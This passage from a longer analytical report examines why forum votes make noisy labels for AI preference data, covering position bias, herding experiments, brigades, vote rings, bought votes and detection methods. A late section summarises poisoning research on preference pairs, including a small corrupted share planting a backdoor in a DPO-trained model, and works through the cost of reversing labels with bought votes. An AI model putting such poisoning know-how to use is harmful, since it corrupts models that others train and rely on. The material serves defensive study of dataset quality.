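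The result depends on the estimated exposure. C stays ahead as long as the estimated propensity is below 37.5%, but at 50% its total falls to 30 and the label reverses. Very low propensities also make the totals unstable, because one vote for a reply that only 2% of visitors saw counts as 50. If nobody saw a reply, no weight can recover what readers would have thought of it. The method also assumes that the people who saw C would have voted much like those who didn't, which is doubtful if only the most patient readers scroll that far.

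A company can measure propensities by randomizing the order of the items it shows. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) did this with ten million recommendations of research articles, shuffling some lists and comparing how often people clicked at each rank. Outside researchers can't use this method on Reddit because they don't control the order of replies.

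Researchers also cannot look up who saw each post. As Stoddard put it, an article with 5 votes may have had 5 viewers or 500. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman used Stack Exchange's dated vote records to reconstruct roughly how the answers ranked when each vote arrived. Reddit publishes no such records, so a comment's past ranks are lost unless someone recorded the page at the time. Glenski and Weninger add that a nested comment's visibility depends on the rank of every comment above it in the chain as well as on its own.

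In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) try to adjust Stack Exchange votes without using view counts, noting that explicit exposure data are hard to obtain. They model the chance that each vote is positive from the answer's quality, rank, relative length and earlier votes. They then estimate how people would have voted if every answer had the same rank and earlier votes. If two answers each have three upvotes, but one earned them in first place and the other in second, the method rates the answer in second place higher.

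The resulting order agreed better with GPT-4o's judgments of quality than the site's own order did, but this shows only agreement with another model, since nobody knows the true quality of the answers. The method also treats length as the only feature of an answer that affects both its position and its votes. A well-known author or a clear opening line could also affect both, and the method would attribute some of that influence to position or quality. Because it uses only the votes people cast, it still leaves out readers who saw an answer and moved on.

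Another approach leaves the votes unchanged and removes signs of timing from what the model learns. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with a large collection that includes votes on stories, jokes and mathematics answers. They searched for features that predict votes for reasons outside the text, such as the time of day. For each feature, they compared only items that shared it, deleted it from the text, or subtracted its estimated effect from the model's score.

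For story votes, removing about 70 such features made the model worse at telling well-voted stories from others. Its score fell from 0.79 to about 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. The model had therefore probably learned some context rather than quality, though not all of those features concerned timing. The correction works only for differences that show up in the text or the records. If two similar stories went up together and one happened to land at the top of the page, neither the text nor the posting time would show why it got more votes.

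## Herding: votes that follow earlier votes

Herding means voting under the influence of the score already shown. For example, if 500 people read each of two equally good replies, one showing 12 points and the other 1, herding would lead more of them to upvote the first. In the exposure formula $S=N\times a$, position bias changes $N$, the number of people who see the reply, while herding changes $a$, the rate at which they approve of it. Herding would therefore distort scores even if a dataset builder knew how many people had seen every reply.

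On most forums, an extra upvote both raises a reply's displayed score and moves the reply up the page, so separating the two effects usually takes an experiment.

### Adding vote counts to a list

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tested whether seeing vote counts changes how people vote, with the list of science stories they had used to measure position bias. They estimated each story's appeal and the chance that people looked at each place in the list, using votes cast when the order was random and no counts were shown. They multiplied the two to predict the votes if counts made no difference. They then showed new participants the stories with the number of earlier votes beside each one.

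Relative to that expectation, stories with counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as stories in the bottom quarter. Similar comparisons gave a factor of three for appeal and four for position, so the count mattered about half as much as either. The factor of two for counts is rough because participants saw a top-quarter count only 165 times and a bottom-quarter count 76,110 times.

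The counts also affected people who read further. Participants who opened a full story recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. The rate also rose when Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories with and without counts, so the increase didn't come only from people opening better stories. Participants who opened at least one story opened an average of 4.3 without counts and 2.5 with them, which suggests that they used the counts as a substitute for reading.

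Even so, the final votes matched the stories' appeal about as well whether or not counts were shown. The counts came from real earlier votes, which mostly favoured appealing stories. An early vote unrelated to quality could do more harm, and two field experiments tested this by adding random votes.

### One random vote

For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment with a news site that resembles Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

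A planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become 6.6%. The effect accumulated, and comments given a planted upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two roughly cancelled out.

A planted vote could raise a score without changing anyone's opinion, either by drawing more people to vote on a site where most votes are upvotes or by attracting people who upvote everything. The researchers could check both explanations because they followed the same users over time. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that planted votes increased voting, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. Groups of users changed the proportion of upvotes they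 gave, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Positive herding also varied by topic, appearing in comments on politics, business, and culture and society but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, with equal probability, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted the planted vote. A separate program did the same for the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's "rising" list.

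| | Unnamed news site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Order on the page | By time | By score and age | By estimated approval |
| Average final score after one upvote | 25% higher | 11.02% higher | No clear change |
| Average final score after one downvote | No lasting change | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |

The paper gives the number of Reddit comments as 96,486 in one place and 128,316 in another. The smaller figure is probably right, because counting the 31,830 downvoted comments twice gives exactly the larger one.

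A more serious oddity is that the comment groups contain 35,704 upvoted comments but only 28,952 untreated ones. Equal odds would almost never produce a gap that large, so something other than the random draw seems to have affected which comments entered the comparison, and the 37.4% deserves some caution. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size, as they should be.

### Why the two sites gave different results

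The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied listed comments chronologically, so a planted vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position. On Reddit, a planted vote changed both. The Reddit figures therefore combine the effects of herding and exposure, and Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to greater visibility. The combined effect is what matters to someone building a dataset from Reddit, but it doesn't show how much readers' judgments changed.

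Page order may also explain why a downvote hurt Reddit comments so much. Under the published "best" formula, a new comment with only its automatic upvote has a ranking value of 0.38. One more upvote raises this to 0.55, while one downvote lowers it to 0.16. The downvoted comment then ranks below every neighbouring comment that nobody has voted on, and in a long thread it can drop out of the 200 comments that Reddit displays by default. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why downvoted comments did so badly. Most of the comments they sampled were already on display, so an upvote could do less to increase their visibility.

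They didn't record each comment's position, so they couldn't test this explanation. The sites also differed in that the unnamed one let users mark one another as friends or enemies. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that friends were correcting the planted downvotes. Reddit users mostly interact with strangers, so fewer people there are ready to counter a downvote on someone's comment.

Upvoted comments did not clearly score higher on average than untreated ones, but tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did find a difference. That difference was no longer clear when the upvote came an hour after the comment. For posts, delaying the upvote by an hour had little effect on the results.

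### What the averages hide

Half of the posts in the Reddit experiment finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes from other users. A tiny number scored in the thousands, so an average mostly reflects those few.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 comments end with 2 points and the other 10 end with 2,000. The average is about 22. If early downvotes keep four of those ten at 2 points, the average falls 36%, to about 14, even though the other 996 scores are unchanged.

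The experiment seems to have worked in much this way. A downvote lowered a comment's chance of reaching 2,000 points by 46.6%, and an upvote raised a post's chance by 24.6%. The typical post changed much less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that an upvote left the median score at 2 and a downvote lowered it to 1.

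An early vote therefore leaves most preference pairs unchanged but changes a few greatly. Those few include some of the pairs with the widest margins in the data, which are the pairs a builder would normally trust most.

### How far success can drift from quality

Field experiments show the average effect of an early vote, but each comment collects votes only once. The Music Lab experiments measured how popular the same items became in several separate runs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

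Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as the measure of quality. Others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started from zero downloads, so a song's success could differ between them only through chance and the influence of earlier choices.

Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Which songs became popular also varied more from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

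Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, each participant saw the songs in a random grid, so the download counts could influence people but the order could not. In the other, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like answers on Stack Exchange. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the column. Herding alone weakened the link between a song's quality and its success, and ranking by popularity weakened it further.

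In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran a music market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them an inverted popularity chart, which presented the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Music is a matter of taste, so these results may exaggerate herding for answers that readers can check. A programmer who runs the code in an answer and gets an error has a good reason to ignore the answer's score.

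### Herding on Stack Exchange

Burghardt and colleagues concluded that the bandwagon effect was "not very significant" on Stack Exchange, but they found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when there were many answers to choose from. Part of this increase may be due to position, since accepted answers moved to the top of the page at the time. Either way, Anthropic's formula for Stack Exchange counts the asker's opinion twice, through the bonus for acceptance and through the votes that acceptance attracts.

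In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) found a larger effect. Good answers attract both early and late votes, so the two would rise together even without herding. To separate herding from quality, they used instrumental variables, which change the early votes but affect later votes only through those early votes. Their instruments were how soon an answer arrived and its place in the order of arrival. An answer that arrives early has more time to collect early votes, whatever its quality.

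They treated the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early. On the network's sites for English, mathematics and computer users, controlling for quality removed roughly half of the apparent influence of those votes, but the rest was still statistically significant. The same adjustment left the estimated influence of position about the same for mathematics and raised it by 44% to 87% on the other two sites. Studies that simply correlate early votes with later ones therefore probably overstate herding and may understate position bias.

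These estimates depend on the untestable assumption that arrival time has no other connection to later votes. That assumption could fail if fast answers tend to be short, or if late ones borrow from earlier ones. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the answerer's reputation, but reputation is only a rough guide to expertise. They also assumed that every voter saw the answers in the default order.

The estimate was highest for the computer site, although IT was one of the topics without herding in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. A dataset builder therefore can't assume that votes on technical questions are free of herding.

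### Why removing the first vote doesn't repair the score

An extreme example shows how one vote can decide which reply in a pair scores higher. Two equally good replies, A and B, each start with one automatic point, and someone plants an upvote on A. Another 100 people then each upvote one of the two. In one version, they choose independently, with even odds. In the other, their chance of choosing a reply is proportional to its displayed score, so the first person is twice as likely to choose A as B.

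| | Independent votes | Votes that follow the score |
|---|---|---|
| A leads with the planted vote included | 54% | 75% |
| A leads after the site deletes the planted vote | 46% | 74% |
| B leads after the site deletes the planted vote | 46% | 25% |

Deleting the planted vote makes the contest fair again if people vote independently, but it hardly helps if they follow the score, because A's lead then consists of sincere votes from real people. Adding voters doesn't solve this either. With 1,000 people, the planted vote gives A only a 51% chance of leading if they vote independently, but A still leads 75% of the time if they follow the score.

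Real herding is much weaker than this, but the Reddit experiment shows the same pattern. Glenski and Weninger subtracted every planted vote before comparing the scores, and the differences remained. A site that deletes an accidental or purchased vote a week later will therefore leave most of its effect in place.

Herding also changes which labels are likely to be wrong. When voters make mistakes independently, the worse reply rarely wins unless the scores are close. In the example without any planted vote, 100 independent voters would give one of the two equally good replies at least twice the other's score in about 1 pair in 1,000. Voters who followed the score would produce a gap that large in about two-thirds of pairs. A high score ratio is therefore weaker evidence that one reply is better when votes follow earlier votes.

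The later-reply rule filters out herding only when it favours the earlier reply. The rule assumes that a later reply with a higher score must have a higher approval rate, but herding can raise the approval rate itself. Suppose 300 people see each of two replies and would normally upvote either one 4% of the time. If a lucky first vote raises the later reply's rate by 32% throughout, to about 5.3%, that reply ends with about 16 upvotes against 12, and the rule keeps the pair. If the earlier reply gets the lucky vote instead, the rule discards the pair.

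### Hiding the scores

Herding requires a visible score, so a site could try to prevent it by hiding scores. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to 24 hours. But the page still sorts comments by their hidden scores, according to ITGeared, so position bias remains and readers can guess that the top comment is popular.

*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 68 matched subreddits about software and data science, some of which hid scores. The subreddits that hid scores had more contributions, both good and bad, but fewer that included code, which takes more effort to write. The study found little to no evidence that hiding scores reduced the attention early comments received.

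This is weak evidence against hiding scores as a remedy for herding. Moderators chose the setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Tausczik and Cupani also judged attention by the shape of the discussions and who replied to whom, rather than by whether votes became a better guide to quality.

Dev and colleagues suggest showing people the score only after they have voted, so that it can't influence their vote. They also suggest blocking votes for a fixed time after a question appears, which would reduce the lead that the first answers can build up before others arrive. Hiding scores leaves that lead in place, but if votes are blocked, some early readers would never come back to vote. Hiding scores also slows readers down, since the participants in Hogg and Lerman's experiment took about 20% less time when they could see the counts.

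## Organised voting: brigades, vote rings, bought votes and bots

In the herding experiments, researchers planted a single vote and subtracted it before comparing scores. People who organise votes for their own ends secretly plant dozens, which stay in the score unless the site finds them.

Four kinds of organised voting affect forum data:

| Kind | Who votes | Why | What the vote expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
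| Brigade | Real users who arrive together, usually from another community | To support or punish one side | Usually a sincere opinion, but from outside the community |
| Vote ring | Accounts that repeatedly vote for one another | To gain reputation and privileges | Loyalty to the author |
| Bought votes | Accounts that a seller controls or pays | Money | The buyer's instructions |
| Bots | Software | Whatever the operator wants | The operator's instructions |

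These kinds of organised voting overlap, because sellers use bots and one person with several accounts can run a vote ring alone. A rewarded vote can also reflect a real opinion. On GitHub, where programmers share software, users star projects much as forum members upvote posts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) counts a star as fake if someone bought it, traded it for another star or gave it in return for a gift. People who starred a project for a gift may still have liked it, but their stars aren't evidence that they did.

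Brigades are the hardest kind of organised voting to classify as error. Suppose 200 members of a subreddit vote on two replies, and 60% prefer reply A. A link elsewhere then brings in 100 visitors, 90% of whom prefer reply B. A now has 130 supporters and B has 170, so the label favours B. If the visitors read both replies, the label is right for the combined crowd. It misleads only a developer who wanted the views of the subreddit's members, perhaps because they know the subject better. But visitors who downvote everyone on the other side haven't compared the replies, so their votes are systematic error, like a member's downvotes on rival answers.

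### Brigades between subreddits

Reddit publicly shows who wrote a comment but not who voted on it, so researchers measure attacks between subreddits by counting comments. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues analysed 1.8 billion comments in 36,000 subreddits from January 2014 to April 2017 in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018), and found 137,113 cases in which a post in one subreddit linked to a post in another.

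Kumar and colleagues matched each linked post with an unlinked post made at about the same time in the same subreddit. They then counted comments by members of the linking subreddit in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared. These comments increased 8.8-fold on average under the linked posts and 1.6-fold under the unlinked ones. The researchers called any increase above 1.6-fold a mobilisation and found 22,075. Because 1.6 is an average, some unlinked posts would exceed it too, so the total probably includes increases that the link didn't cause.

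A classifier trained on crowdworkers' ratings then labelled each linking post as hostile or not. Hostile posts started 1,809 mobilisations, or 1.3% of all the links. This count is approximate because the classifier was about 80% accurate in tests. In one case, a member of r/conspiracy linked to a thread in r/Documentaries, calling the people there brainwashed and complaining that they downvoted anyone who doubted the usual account of the 9/11 attacks. Several members of r/conspiracy followed the link and posted angry comments.

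Fewer than 1% of the linking communities started 74% of the hostile mobilisations. The linking and targeted communities often discussed the same subject from opposing positions, as r/conspiracy and r/worldnews do. Very active members posted the links, and much less active members followed them. These followers mostly talked to one another and jointly attacked a few local members. If their votes followed the same pattern, they would mostly damage the scores of a few authors.

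*Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, also from 2018, used a different method, based on whether an author's comments were welcome in each community. It found that 77.2% of conflicts went both ways, though often with unequal intensity. Large subreddits had more conflicts than small ones, but most of their conflicts were minor.

These results suggest that brigades are a small problem for subreddits about cooking or engineering and a larger one for political subreddits. But the results leave out people who followed a link and voted without commenting, and brigades that formed in private chats or on other websites. Neutral links started 20,266 mobilisations, about 11 times as many as hostile ones. Votes from these visitors change whose preferences a score reflects, just as a brigade's votes do.

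### Vote rings on Stack Overflow

*Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* reviewed 1,697 posts about cheating from the discussion boards of Stack Overflow and its parent network. Vote rings came up more than any other scheme, but the study found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so this doesn't show that rings are the most common kind of cheating.

Some rings work within a single thread. One member asks a question, friends answer it, and they all upvote one another. One forum user complained that students from a single university had created dozens of accounts, answered each other's questions with mostly plagiarised text and voted for the results. In other rings, a member upvotes a friend's posts across many threads.

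A small ring can change preference pairs on a question with few votes. In a ring of four, each member's answer gets three extra upvotes. Under Anthropic's rounding, these raise an answer with 2 net upvotes from a rounded score of 2 to 3, so it can now form a pair with an equally good answer that didn't get the extra votes.

Rings can also exploit acceptance. One forum member answered a question that offered a bounty and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the bounty ended, a new user posted a near copy of the answer with some names in the code changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. Anthropic's formula would give the copy the bonus for acceptance.

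Stack Overflow's main automatic defence is serial-vote reversal. When one member votes on many posts by the same author within a short time, a daily process removes the votes. It catches friends who promote each other and people who downvote out of revenge. It also catches sincere admirers. The help page quoted in the study gives the example of someone who finds a great answer and then upvotes everything its author has written. One member lost 1,820 reputation points in a single reversal, equal to 182 upvotes at ten points each.

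Because Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom, the researchers looked for rings among members who answered each other's questions. They used an algorithm that divides users into groups with many links inside and few outside, then flagged closed groups that behaved suspiciously. They also flagged members whose reputation grew unusually fast. To check the results, they looked at whether Stack Overflow had ever removed votes from the flagged members:

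| Rule for flagging members | Members checked | Share with votes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed group with at least 8 answers to one another, all within 24 hours | 111 | 73% |
| Closed group with at least 10 answers to one another, all accepted | 64 | 69% |
| Closed group with near-identical questions | 81 | 41% |
| Reputation growth more than 130 times the average | 91 | 87% |

The last column probably overstates how often the rules were right. Stack Overflow also removes votes when the voter closes their own account, so innocent members can lose votes too. This is more likely for members who receive more votes, which may be why the rule based on fast growth did best. The members it "confirmed" averaged 19,190 points and had lost only 147.

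The study's other figures imply that, for the rule in the first row, roughly one in eight of the unflagged members in the comparison sample had also lost votes. The rule's reported recall, the share of cheats it finds, was 89%. But that figure counts only the cheats missed in a small sample, and the whole site has far more unflagged members, so the true recall could be much lower.

Stack Overflow seems to miss some rings as well. Of the 37 groups that the first rule flagged, the site had removed votes from every member in 54% and from at least one member in 81%. Where it penalised only some members, the others may have been innocent or overlooked.

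Of the groups with at least one penalised member, 80% had votes removed while the members were still answering each other, and 87% within two weeks. The share didn't rise over the following two weeks. A public data dump made days after a burst of voting may therefore include votes that are later removed.

### Votes for sale

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports a price of two cents per upvote and estimates that about 40 cents' worth would raise a planted post's score into the range of posts that chatbots quote. The price comes from a seller's own page, which doesn't prove that the votes are delivered or that Reddit keeps them.

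Some buyers have had results. In The Next Web (2017), the marketing firm Hack PR described how it promoted a story by buying upvotes on Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs. The post became the most popular on r/politics, and the firm bought more votes each time another news outlet covered the story. It had also sent the link to more than 20,000 media contacts, so the bought votes can't explain all of the story's success.

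The consulting firm Thinkst ran a more controlled test with fake accounts it had created. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* reports that the firm easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. It had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million, but could still push posts down, in one case from 70 points to 30. Downvotes worked best soon after a post appeared, because a post that drops out of sight attracts few genuine upvotes.

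Moderators identified 20 of the 50 fake accounts on r/netsec, or 40%. This is one of the few detection rates from a test where someone knew exactly which accounts were fake. But it covers only volunteer moderators on one subreddit, and Reddit's automated systems have changed a great deal since.

Both examples concern posts, which compete with everything else in a subreddit. A comment competes only with others in its thread, so it needs fewer votes to rise. Under the published "best" formula, a new comment with three bought upvotes and its automatic one scores 0.71, which ranks it above a comment with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes, at 0.68. At two cents each, the three votes cost six cents, and as with any planted vote, genuine votes may follow.

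### Finding accounts that move together

Serial-vote reversal checks the votes one account gives one author, so it misses fifty accounts that each vote once for the same reply, which is what a vote buyer usually gets. To find such groups, platforms look for lockstep voting, where the same accounts vote on the same items at about the same times.

He and colleagues built a detector for GitHub that uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook had used to find fake likes. A set of accounts $U$ and a set of projects $R$ are in lockstep if

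$$|U|\ge n,\qquad |R|\ge m,$$

and each project in $R$ received stars from at least $\rho n$ of the accounts within a period of length $\Delta t$. The settings were $n=50$, $m=10$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\Delta t=30$ days. A suspicious group therefore has at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, and each project got at least 25 stars from those accounts within 30 days.

The thresholds have to be high because honest people also vote on the same posts. If two people each vote on 100 posts a month, chosen at random from a million, they will have 0.01 posts in common on average. If they both choose their 100 from a single subreddit with 500 posts a month, they will have 20 in common on average without any coordination.

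The detector also looks for throwaway accounts, which star one project, do almost nothing else and then become inactive. Some real users do this too, so it counts these accounts only when at least 50 of them starred the same project. The two methods flagged 6 million stars on 26,254 projects between July 2019 and December 2024.

Some of these projects had not bought stars, since fake accounts also seem to star popular projects to look more natural. The last step therefore kept only projects that appeared to have benefited from fake stars. A project had to have at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected stars and these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected stars also had to make up more than 10% of its total. This left 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts.

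To estimate how much the detector misses, He and colleagues tried it on a known network of accounts that promoted malicious software. It found 688 of the 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of the 15,672 accounts (76%). They couldn't measure how many of its accusations were false, because nothing on GitHub shows whether a star is genuine. Instead, they checked how many of the flagged projects and accounts no longer existed:

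| | Random sample | Flagged before the last step | Flagged after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects deleted | 5.0% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Accounts deleted | 3.5% | 18.8% | 57.1% |

This is good evidence that the detector finds suspicious projects, but weaker evidence about individual accounts, since 43% of those flagged still existed. GitHub may have missed them, or they may belong to innocent people. About 15% of the flagged accounts also wrote code and created projects, and He and colleagues couldn't always tell whether these accounts were real, even after checking a sample by hand.

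Fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month. But in July 2024, the detector found fake-star campaigns for 16.7% of the projects that received at least 50 stars. If forum votes follow a similar pattern, a tiny share of fake votes could affect a sizable share of the popular replies that preference datasets use most.

GitHub publishes who starred what and when, so outsiders could run this detector. They can't do the same for Reddit or Stack Exchange. The companies behind those sites can also use evidence that no outsider has, such as the IP addresses from which accounts connect. The main methods complement one another:

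| Method | What it looks for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-vote reversal | One account voting on many posts by the same author | Many accounts that each vote once |
| Lockstep detection | The same accounts voting together repeatedly | One-off brigades and small purchases |
| Account signals | New, barely used or unusually fast accounts | Old accounts with realistic histories |
| Network signals | Accounts that share a connection | Separate people who agree to vote together |

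A brigade is especially hard to catch because its members are real people with ordinary accounts who may never act together again. Small vote purchases are also hard to catch. The 20 upvotes in Novaknown's example are well below the 50 that the GitHub detector requires.

### Reddit's removals and the arrival of AI accounts

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in a June 2026 post that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. It had never disclosed such a figure before, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Social Media Today later described the removals as votes on posts, so it isn't clear whether the total includes votes on comments, the votes that preference pairs use.

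The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many votes Reddit receives. Van der Sar, in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, puts Reddit's daily users at more than 130 million. If 41% of them are logged in, as in the third quarter of 2026, about 53 million people can vote each day. Reddit would be revoking about 4% of votes if these people cast an average of one vote a day, and about 15% if they cast one every four days.

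Neither percentage would show how many fake votes remain. A rise in removals could mean more cheating or better detection. Reddit also says it has cut false positives (genuine activity wrongly flagged) by more than 40%. Without the rate before or after, outsiders can't tell how many sincere votes it deletes.

Reddit now uses language models to find coordinated behaviour and checks accounts for suspicious signs at sign-up, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Since March 2026 it has also asked some users to prove they are human, for instance with a passkey (a login credential stored on their device), but only when an account's behaviour looks automated, such as when it posts too quickly. Approved bots carry a label, and Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*.

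Digg, a rival site, shut down the same month after failing to contain its bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Verification confirms that a person is behind an account, but that person can still sell votes or post text generated by a language model. Reddit allows AI-written posts and comments, although moderators can ban them in their own subreddits, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit also lets users hide their posting history, and moderators have reported that bot farms use this setting to avoid detection.

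Huffman has cited automated traffic as a key reason for requiring people to log in to Reddit (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026). The requirement might make automated reading harder, but it won't directly stop fake votes, because voting has always required an account.

Accounts run by language models create another problem because they write replies as well as vote. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers were caught posting AI-generated comments in r/changemyview as an experiment. Any real users who upvoted those comments expressed a sincere preference, but a dataset builder who collected the thread would have stored machine-written text as a human reply.

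SHP includes r/changemyview, but all the posts in the dataset date from before 2023, when chatbots that could pass for human commenters were only just becoming widely available, so modern AI accounts can have had very little influence on it. Older bots, vote rings and bought votes could have affected it, and an updated version would also have to deal with AI accounts.

### Which pairs are easiest to reverse

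With a gap of $g$ points between two replies, it takes $g+1$ upvotes on the lower one to reverse the pair. If each account also downvotes the higher reply, every account changes the gap by two points, so just over half as many accounts are enough:

| Scores | Gap | Upvotes needed on the lower reply | Accounts needed if each votes on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 and 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
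| 300 and 280 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| 40 and 12 | 28 | 29 | 15 |
| 300 and 200 | 100 | 101 | 51 |

Pairs with low scores are usually the easiest to reverse because their gaps can't be large unless one reply is far below zero. But pairs with high scores can be just as easy to reverse when the gap is narrow. For example, reversing scores of 300 and 280 takes fewer votes than reversing 40 and 12. Thinkst's 50 accounts could have reversed every pair in the table except the last, which they would have brought to a tie.

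Organisers don't necessarily target the pairs that are easiest to reverse. A company that buys votes wants readers, so it has more reason to pay for votes in a popular thread than in a forgotten one. Brigades follow links, often to discussions that are already attracting attention. But vote rings are more likely to affect quiet questions, where a few friends can outvote everyone else.

The later-reply rule only partly protects against bought votes. In the example thread, reply A was posted first and has 40 points, while reply C was posted last and has 15. If someone buys 26 upvotes for C, it leads A by 41 to 40, and the rule adds a pair that marks C as better. At two cents a vote, this costs 52 cents. Buying votes for A would change nothing, because the rule already excludes the pairs that A wins.

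One boosted reply can also affect many pairs. SHP collects up to 50 comments per post, so a late comment pushed to the top of a full thread could become the preferred reply in as many as 49 pairs. The usual number would be far lower, since SHP's training set averages about nine pairs per post. These errors aren't independent, because all the affected pairs have the same preferred reply.

### How few corrupted pairs change a model

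Researchers study deliberate corruption of training data under the name of poisoning. Several have tried it on preference pairs, and two of their experiments used SHP:

| Study | Data | Corrupted pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best-of-Venom* | SHP | 3,500 added to 349,000 | About 1% |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Anthropic's purpose-made comparisons | 2,000 added | 4.6% |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack* | A small sample of SHP | 7 altered among 50 | 14% |

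The researchers chose these amounts, so they aren't estimates of the minimum that would work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) used only 50 pairs because one of its methods takes too much computing on larger sets. The 1% in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) is more informative about real datasets because that paper added the corrupted pairs to the full SHP training set.

Other experiments used even smaller shares. According to the summary in *SAFER* (2025), one team needed to corrupt only 0.5% of the data to give a model trained with DPO a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave harmfully when it appears in a prompt. Another team manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. In a dataset the size of SHP, these shares would be about 1,900 and 1,200 pairs.

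Wu's random swaps reduced accuracy only slightly, even at much higher rates, but a poisoner chooses corrupted pairs that all shift the model in the same direction. A poisoned model can also keep its overall accuracy, because the attack may change its behaviour only on a narrow subject.

The share of all labels that organised votes change can understate their effect on a narrow subject. Suppose that in 400 of SHP's 385,563 pairs, one of the two replies recommends a certain brand of pan, and that reply wins half the time. If organised votes reverse 150 of the 200 losses, the replies that recommend the brand win 350 of the 400 pairs. A reward model that can't otherwise tell the pairs apart would give the brand a bonus of $\log(350/50)$, or about 1.95. That would overturn a true preference of 80 to 20, although only 0.04% of all labels have changed.

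Real vote buyers would find this harder than the researchers did. A poisoner in an experiment chooses which pairs go into the training data, while someone who buys votes has to get past the site's detection and the builder's selection rules. Most buyers also want to reach readers, not train a model. Their campaigns promote different brands and opinions, so their influence on any one subject should largely cancel out. Anything the campaigns have in common won't cancel out. If most bought votes go to replies that read like advertisements, a reward model could learn to favour that style whatever the product.

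## Filters applied when the dataset is built

A dataset builder can't see who voted or undo a bought vote, but can choose which pairs to keep using only public information, such as scores, posting times, authors' names, the community and the text itself. At best, filtering reduces the share of wrong labels without correcting any, and it also changes what kinds of replies remain.

| Filter | What it reduces | What it misses | Tested alone on forum votes? |
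|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | Chance, stray clicks and lone grudges among replies with few votes | Narrow gaps between popular replies, and most systematic error | Apparently not |
| Minimum gap or score ratio | Chance, stray clicks, small vote rings | Exposure, herding, large campaigns | Gap: yes, on Stack Exchange. Ratio: only together with a cap |
| Later-reply rule | Head starts | Late replies with larger audiences, and herding or bought votes that favour the later reply | Apparently not |
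| Length balancing | Votes for length as such | Other features of style | Yes, on Stack Exchange |
| Cap on pairs per post | The influence of any one thread or reply | Wrong labels among the pairs that remain | Apparently not |
| Removing bots, moderators and deleted users | Automated notices, official announcements, missing text | Fake voters and undeclared AI authors | Apparently not |
| Choice of communities | Brigades, votes for jokes or allegiance | Errors that all communities share | In part: between websites, and between subjects on Stack Exchange |

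### How wide a gap chance can produce

Suppose the same people see two equally appealing replies, so each upvote is equally likely to go to either. If the replies collect 27 upvotes between them, the only result closer than 15 to 12 is 14 to 13, so

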